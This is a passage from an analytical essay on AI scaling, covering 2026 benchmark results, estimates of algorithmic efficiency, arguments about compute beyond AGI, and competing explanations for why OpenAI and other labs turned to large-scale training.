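Rapid progress continued despite the 2024 reports. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at launch scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

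FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected many problems and cut the set from 50 to 43.

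Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

These results weaken some sceptical arguments more than others. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new, the ability Sutskever and Chollet said was missing, so a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is evidence against the strongest version of their case. But the test doesn't measure how much practice a lab gave its model beforehand, and Sutskever's complaint was partly that models need far too much. He had also said only that pretraining was running out, so he would have predicted progress through a different kind of training.

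The results also don't show that scale was responsible, because a lab may change the network's size, the training text, the reinforcement learning and the amount of inference compute between one model and the next. ARC Prize's own figures show how much method can matter. Astra's 62.7% came from a standard *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day, the same underlying model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

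The steady rise in the Capabilities Index has a similar weakness. GPT-5 continued the upward trend although it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a smooth trend can hide a change in how a lab produces its gains. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that models may be mastering problems people already know how to state and check, in which case fast progress up to human ability doesn't imply equally fast progress beyond it.

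### How much better algorithms contributed

Researchers measure *algorithmic efficiency* by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval means efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Genewein and colleagues use an annual factor of 3 and cite a later study of many benchmarks that estimates about 6.

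They multiply this by the growth in actual compute to get *effective compute*. The table shows the algorithms' share in doublings, assuming that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year.

| Efficiency estimate | Gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, low end | 1.8 times | 7 times | 30% |
| 2024 study, central estimate | 2.8 times | 11 times | 43% |
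| 2024 study, high end | 5.3 times | 21 times | 55% |
| Later study, many benchmarks | 6 times | 24 times | 56% |

The estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether hardware or algorithms contributed more. The 2024 study also used results from before reasoning models. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning methods cut the necessary pretraining compute tenfold, that change was worth about two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year.

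Prices are an even less direct measure. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023, but some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

Dividing progress into a share from compute and a share from algorithms is also a little artificial, because labs use huge amounts of compute to find better algorithms, and some algorithms work only on big models. Reinforcement learning on final answers, for example, needs a model that already gets some of them right. A lab with few chips might never discover that such a method works, even if its researchers were clever. With many chips but no new method, a lab would get a modest improvement at high cost, like that of GPT-4.5.

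CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example of ingenuity beating scale. It projected that a model would need a billion dollars of training to reach a pass rate of about 80% on one test, and a trillion to reach 90%. Users had already exceeded both rates by finding better ways to apply existing models. *o1 a technical primer*, however, argues that inference scaling may be an example of Sutton's bitter lesson, because the lesson was about search as well as learning. Inventing o1 took ingenuity, and it gave labs another use for compute.

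### Whether compute could be enough beyond AGI

In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, considered what would happen after a lab built AGI. They define AGI as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts who had worked together on a problem for ten years.

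Their case for compute starts from the growth of effective compute, which they round to tenfold a year. After a decade at that rate, a lab that could run one AGI at the start could run 10 billion, more than one for every person alive. These copies could also run faster than people and share what they learned. The researchers find it hard to argue that together they wouldn't amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy was smarter than a person. They suggest the main question may be whether the growth can last, since money, chips and energy would have to keep increasing too.

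The researchers don't claim that more compute always means more intelligence. Brute force alone fails even in chess, where programs got strong through better ways of choosing which moves to search. Some mathematical problems grow so fast that extra hardware barely helps. Nobody knows how much a group of near-identical agents gains from each additional member, so the researchers call for scaling laws for groups.

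Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the number of artificial researchers a lab could run grew tenfold a year, it would reach 18 times the original number in about 15 months. But they would still have to wait for experiments, since processes such as chemical reactions take the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

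One objection they consider is the *abstraction barrier*, the idea that a system trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, all of it written before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts like universal gravitation. If so, machines would need to form new concepts from observation and experiment, which can go only as fast as the physical world allows.

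Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, reply that obstacles like this one aren't really shortages of compute. They argue that a model can generate endless text but can't supply an outside check on whether the text is true. They also apply LeCun's arithmetic to an agent's environment. If a purchase takes six steps and websites respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, the agent succeeds on its first attempt in only 53% of cases. At 80%, the figure falls to 26%. They propose training agents in commercial marketplaces, where payments and deliveries show what happened. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces. Their calculation leaves out retries, but their point about outside checks fits the evidence so far from reasoning models, which improved most where a program could grade the answer.

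Genewein and colleagues say, with low confidence, that AI will probably either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They think progress is less likely to stop exactly at human level. Their argument about copies depends on already having a working AGI to copy, so it can't show that scale will produce the first one.

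## Why the industry moved to scaling: the explanations compared

OpenAI decided in 2017 that it needed far more compute. DeepMind and Google had much more than OpenAI, but didn't present language models comparable to GPT-3 until well after it appeared in 2020. Within about two years of GPT-3, nearly every leading lab had adopted the same strategy. A good explanation of the move to scaling has to account for all of these events, and the six common explanations lead to different predictions.

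| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Experimental evidence | Labs turn to scale soon after results show that it works |
| Cheaper and better-connected hardware | Labs turn to scale once many chips can train one model, and the lab with the most chips goes first |
| Fear of rivals | Labs spend more when a competitor pulls ahead or threatens to |
| Investors' needs | Labs turn to scale when they have to raise money, because investors like it |
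| Engineering culture | Labs that respect engineers go first, and labs that reward academic papers follow |
| Movement of staff | A lab turns to scale after hiring people from a lab that already has |

### The evidence OpenAI had in 2017

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 came too late to explain OpenAI's decision to scale. In July 2017, two and a half years earlier, Sutskever had asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. By January 2020, OpenAI had also set up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft had put in its first $1 billion. (Amodei dates his group's first measurements to 2019, so Microsoft may have seen some of them before it invested.) The laws confirmed the strategy and made it easier to promote.

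OpenAI did have weaker evidence in 2017. AlexNet's designers, including Sutskever, had written in 2012 that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) quotes this line as an early source of the belief in scale. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Sutskever argued that neural networks, one of the oldest and simplest ideas in AI, had been "right all along" and had only lacked modern hardware. He cited Google's automated design of networks and Facebook's training run on 256 GPUs.

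Even critics of the trend could see that scale helped. *Green AI* (2019), published six months before the scaling laws, urged researchers to value efficiency as well as accuracy. It conceded that spending more on models "still pays off", though "at an increasingly lower rate".

Experimental evidence does not easily explain the early move to scaling, because everyone could read these results. Google and Facebook had produced the two that Sutskever cited, and Baidu published its power laws that December, yet none of the three reorganised around giant training runs. Sutskever himself had drawn a different conclusion in February 2016, when AlexNet was already more than three years old. Experimental evidence is a much better explanation for what happened after GPT-3, when DeepMind began collecting web text within six months.

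### The hardware lottery

The industry may have moved to scaling because of the chips available. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Neural networks are trained by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters. Researchers invented it in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Much of what AlexNet needed had therefore existed for over 20 years by the time it appeared.

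Hooker blames most of the delay on processors. An ordinary processor (CPU) carries out instructions one after another and often has to wait for data from memory. A neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another. A graphics processor (GPU), originally designed for video games, can do thousands of them at once. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

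This account fits the timing of OpenAI's decision quite well, because researchers had only just learned to train one model on many GPUs. But Hooker explains why neural networks beat other methods, and how much to spend on them was a separate decision.

Her argument is also hard to test, as she admits, because nobody knows whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her example is capsule networks, an attempt to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. The example shows that unusual ideas face a handicap, but capsule networks might have lost even without it.

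Researchers also influence what chipmakers build, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out in reply to Hooker. Google designed TPUs because neural networks were already useful to it. According to Hooker, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore tend to design for methods that have already succeeded. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could tie the industry to transformers at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once. So the hardware lottery may better explain why labs stayed with one kind of network than why they began to scale it.

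### DeepMind had the chips and the money

Access to hardware alone does not explain why OpenAI, rather than Google or DeepMind, built GPT-3. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, as many as Sutskever wanted for all of OpenAI. These are a competitor's guesses in an email asking for money, but even if he overestimated Google's total tenfold, Google still had far more GPUs than OpenAI.

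DeepMind wasn't short of money either. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on it in 2019, about 300 times what Gwern thinks GPT-3 cost to train.

An individual researcher had access to far less. Sutskever believed that DeepMind allocated 50 GPUs to each researcher working on question asking, and he had heard that Google Brain's experiments used up part of DeepMind's quotas. At 3 × 10¹³ operations a second each, a reasonable rate for the period, 50 GPUs would have needed more than six years to train GPT-3.

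Google Brain may have had the same problem. David Luan was roughly OpenAI's thirtieth employee and later led Google's work on large language models, according to the notes to *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast interview with him. Summify's machine-written summary of the interview, published under the same title, reports that he blames Google's internal system for allocating resources, the "Brain Credit Marketplace". A machine summary is a weak source, but this one is consistent with Sutskever's remarks about quotas.

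A company could therefore own far more compute than OpenAI and still have no team with enough of it for a single very large training run. Quotas weren't absolute, and DeepMind did obtain thousands of GPUs for AlphaGo. But taking chips away from other teams was harder to justify for a language model, because there was no equivalent of a Go champion to beat.

### Rivals and investors

OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google from the start, but in 2015 and 2016 they responded mainly by recruiting researchers and raising salaries. A lab that fears a rival can feel pressure to move faster without knowing what to buy. By mid-2017 Sutskever thought hardware would decide the contest. He attributed Google Brain's impressive year to its having ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else, and hoped that exclusive access to Cerebras's chips would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

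Competition with China doesn't explain the change at OpenAI, because Musk's email about China came nine days after Sutskever asked for the bigger cluster. The competition may have strengthened a decision the founders were already close to making.

Rivalry works best as an explanation of how quickly labs acted after 2022. Google already had the technology for a chatbot but changed its policy only when a competitor's product took off. However, a rival has to demonstrate something impressive before other labs respond. For example, DeepMind doesn't seem to have answered GPT-2, released in February 2019, with a large language model of its own.

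Investors had a good reason to favour scaling, which Sutskever called "a very low-risk way of investing your resources" (quoted in Calcalist).

Merchant adds that OpenAI used the term AGI most often when it needed money. It put AGI at the centre of its Charter soon after Musk left in 2018, and in the headline when it announced Microsoft's first investment in 2019. But his own timeline shows a large exception in January 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment without mentioning AGI.

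The order of events is evidence against investors being the original cause. Sutskever sent his request for GPUs to the main donor of a nonprofit. The founders then looked for a legal form that could raise enough money to pay for the nonprofit's plans, and they went to investors because they wanted compute.

Venture capital also arrived late, after DeepMind, Google and Anthropic had begun large training runs. Merchant cites OECD figures showing that generative AI start-ups received $1.3 billion in 2022, or 1% of all venture investment in AI, and $17.8 billion in 2023, or 18%. The money helps explain why the runs kept getting bigger and why a lab would find it hard to stop.

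### Engineers, and people who changed labs

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former DeepMind employee, attributes much of the difference between OpenAI and DeepMind to culture. It argues that building GPT-3 was more like writing software for a large network of computers than like ordinary machine learning research, and that many of OpenAI's leaders had spent their careers releasing products. This explanation fits the fact that OpenAI moved to scaling before DeepMind.

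Google fits the cultural explanation less well, because its engineers had designed the TPU and built very large networks before PaLM. Hindsight also weakens the explanation, since anyone who wrote about the two labs after ChatGPT knew which culture had won. Many of the same people led OpenAI in 2016, when they were planning a household robot.

People who moved between labs took their belief in scale with them. Amodei brought it from Baidu to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Luan went from OpenAI to Google and left to start Adept in 2022, the year Google presented PaLM.

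Staff movement can't explain where the belief in scaling came from. Sutskever changed his mind about clusters between February 2016 and June 2017 without changing employer. DeepMind also didn't need to hire anyone from OpenAI to find out that GPT-3 worked, because OpenAI had published the model's size, design and scores. Staff movement explains Anthropic's case very well, but the other labs' only in part.

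The best account combines several of these causes. OpenAI turned to compute in 2017 because engineers had just learned to use many chips for one experiment, and because Sutskever read recent results as proof that doing so mattered more than he had thought. DeepMind held back mainly because it lacked a target. GPT-3's results then persuaded other labs to follow, and after ChatGPT's release, customers, rivals and investors pushed spending much higher.

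### Universities and the taste for bigger models

Most AI researchers don't work at a frontier lab, and it isn't obvious why so many of them also came to work on large models. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in several ways. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were in fact getting "priced out".

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
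|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who went into industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, led on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Demand from Canadian academics for GPUs on their national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

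An earlier study of 171,394 papers found that elite universities and large technology firms had both gained ground since 2012, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020). *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

These figures can't show whether the concentration of resources led researchers to favour scale or resulted from their favouring it. Ahmed and his colleagues also use a model's size as a proxy for its abilities, which is one of the assumptions critics of scaling dispute. If larger models aren't always more capable, a university with smaller models may be less far behind than the size figures suggest. The benchmark row shows the same trend without relying on this assumption.

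Varoquaux and colleagues describe how a preference for bigger models could sustain itself. Researchers win prestige by setting records on a few standard tests, and larger models usually set them. Reviewers then ask everyone else for experiments at a similar scale. University labs can't afford these, so they look for partners in industry, and more of the field works on industry's models. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a similar loop, in which exaggerated claims attract money and attention to the same kind of research.

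Varoquaux and colleagues think this has distorted the field's view of what is useful. They collect cases where small models do as well as large ones or better:

- On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster.
- For predicting the outcome of seizures in epilepsy, one study found deep learning no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical formula.
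- One robot that could serve dishes and do other everyday tasks relied on an image network with 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 megabytes.

They also cite an estimate that getting the error rate on ImageNet down to 5% would take another 567 times as much compute.

These cases are good evidence against the view that every useful application needs a huge model. They are a weaker criticism of the frontier labs, which wanted one system for thousands of tasks rather than the best tool for one. Varoquaux and colleagues claim only that scale gets too much attention, not that it is useless. The self-reinforcing taste for scale explains universities' move to scaling better than OpenAI's, because a norm has to exist before it can reinforce itself, and in 2017 OpenAI was helping to create this one.

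### Whether other methods had a fair chance

Defenders of scaling can reply that researchers tried the alternatives and got worse results. Symbolic AI, in which people write out knowledge as logical rules, dominated the field from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. By Hooker's own account, the two leading AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logic, and so did much of the special hardware built for AI. Symbolic AI had therefore won the hardware lottery by her standard, but neural networks still overtook it once they had suitable chips.

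The labs' own histories support this reply and make it hard to explain the move to scaling as mere fashion. DeepMind spent a decade on ideas from neuroscience and on agents that learn from reward, and OpenAI began with several different projects. Neither lab set out to scale language models, and both began doing so after they had put serious money and talent into other approaches.

The reply is less convincing for the years since about 2020. A new method now has to compete with transformers, which thousands of people have spent years tuning and which run on chips designed for them. If the new method does worse when first tested, nobody can tell whether the idea is bad or just undeveloped. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, sharing computing power more evenly among different goals and approaches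 instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

Labs could test rival methods more fairly, without spending much, by training each design at several sizes with the same compute and similar tuning effort, then comparing how quickly errors fall with scale. A design that started behind the transformer but improved faster would deserve a larger trial. The comparison would still favour designs that run well on existing chips, unless researchers measured compute in operations rather than hours.

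### Whether the goal of AGI favoured scale

Some critics blame the move to scaling on the goal of AGI itself. A lab building a translation program can test it and stop when the translations are good enough, but AGI has no agreed test. Any gain in general ability therefore counts as progress, and no budget is clearly too large. These critics argue that a lab pursuing AGI will eventually prefer the biggest general model it can afford.

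Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse, two of which bear on this argument. In a "goal lottery", which they compare with Hooker's hardware lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. They give OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example. "Generality debt" builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They also note that current AGI efforts favour "sheer computational scale", which leaves most researchers unable to take part.

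The journalist Karen Hao makes a more political version of the case in *Empire of AI* (2025). She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires that took other people's resources and labour in the name of a grand mission.

The goal of building AGI wasn't enough by itself to lead labs to scaling. DeepMind pursued AGI for ten years without scaling up language models, and OpenAI's founders had the same goal in 2016 but thought the main shortage was ideas. The early discoveries about scaling didn't require that goal either. Facebook and Baidu published important results about large training runs while working on ordinary problems like labelling photographs and recognising speech.

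The lack of a clear test for AGI can also work against scaling, as it did when DeepMind held back from language models. A clear test wouldn't necessarily restrain spending. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a very clear one, $100 billion in profits, and a company would probably need enormous data centres to meet it.

The argument does hold for the years after GPT-3. Once scaling had clearly worked, labs aiming at AGI had no natural stopping point, and several made superintelligence their goal before agreeing on whether they had reached AGI. The goal of AGI also gave labs a reason to build a single model that could do everything rather than many small ones, even where small ones would have been cheaper. But customers wanted general models too, so the goal doesn't fully explain the size of the data centres.

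Defenders of the goal think better definitions would solve most of these problems. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Regulators and researchers could then discuss the risks of each level instead of arguing about whether AGI had arrived. Another common reason for keeping the goal is the wish for a single unifying vision, which may help a large field work together.

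Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work reduces some of the confusion, and that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps they describe. They still object that one overarching goal crowds out others, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. But almost any name can attract hype. John McCarthy said he coined "artificial intelligence" because "we had to do something when we were trying to get money", and the field still produced real results.

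Varoquaux and colleagues call general intelligence an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable" goal. "Ill-defined" is fair, but progress in 2025 and 2026 makes "unattainable" much harder to defend, at least for the less demanding definitions.

### Whether the race was avoidable

Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong disagrees, and objects particularly to the idea that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. The reviewer is unsure whether that idea is Mallaby's or Hassabis's, but argues that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are today have still agreed on nuclear non-proliferation.

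That comparison supports a later slowdown better than it supports avoiding the race altogether. Five countries had already tested nuclear weapons when the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking uranium and plutonium. A lab could easily hide a better training method, though not a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

The discovery of scaling was probably close to inevitable. Researchers at Baidu, Facebook, Google and OpenAI had each found part of the case for it by the end of 2017. If OpenAI had never existed, somebody would very likely have trained a model like GPT-3 within a few years, as chips got cheaper and more labs could afford it.

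The race that followed looks more like the result of particular choices, such as Musk's decision to back a competitor to DeepMind and OpenAI's hurried release of ChatGPT. Google had been keeping its chatbot from the public, and without ChatGPT it might have continued to do so for some time. A few years' delay wouldn't have prevented a race, but it would have given safety researchers more time before billions of dollars depended on the next release.

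Hassabis's alternative, a single careful team, had a serious weakness because it required everyone else to trust whoever controlled that team, which after 2014 was Google. Musk and Altman refused, and other people with money and talent could have refused for the same reason.

Internal records from other labs could help decide between these explanations. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI emails public, but nobody has published a comparable set from Google Brain or DeepMind for 2017 to 2020. If those records showed that managers had refused proposals from several teams for a model of GPT-3's size, OpenAI would look like the lab that happened to go first. If nobody had proposed one, OpenAI's choices would seem much more important. Chinese labs' plans from before November 2022 would help show whether those labs were already heading for large models or were responding to American ones.

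Evidence about cooperation is harder to get, because no one seriously tried to reach an agreement when there were only two or three labs to persuade. If the limits on pace that Amodei proposed in 2026 take effect and hold, they will show that competitors can slow down together, but not whether Hassabis, Musk and Altman could have agreed to do so in 2015.
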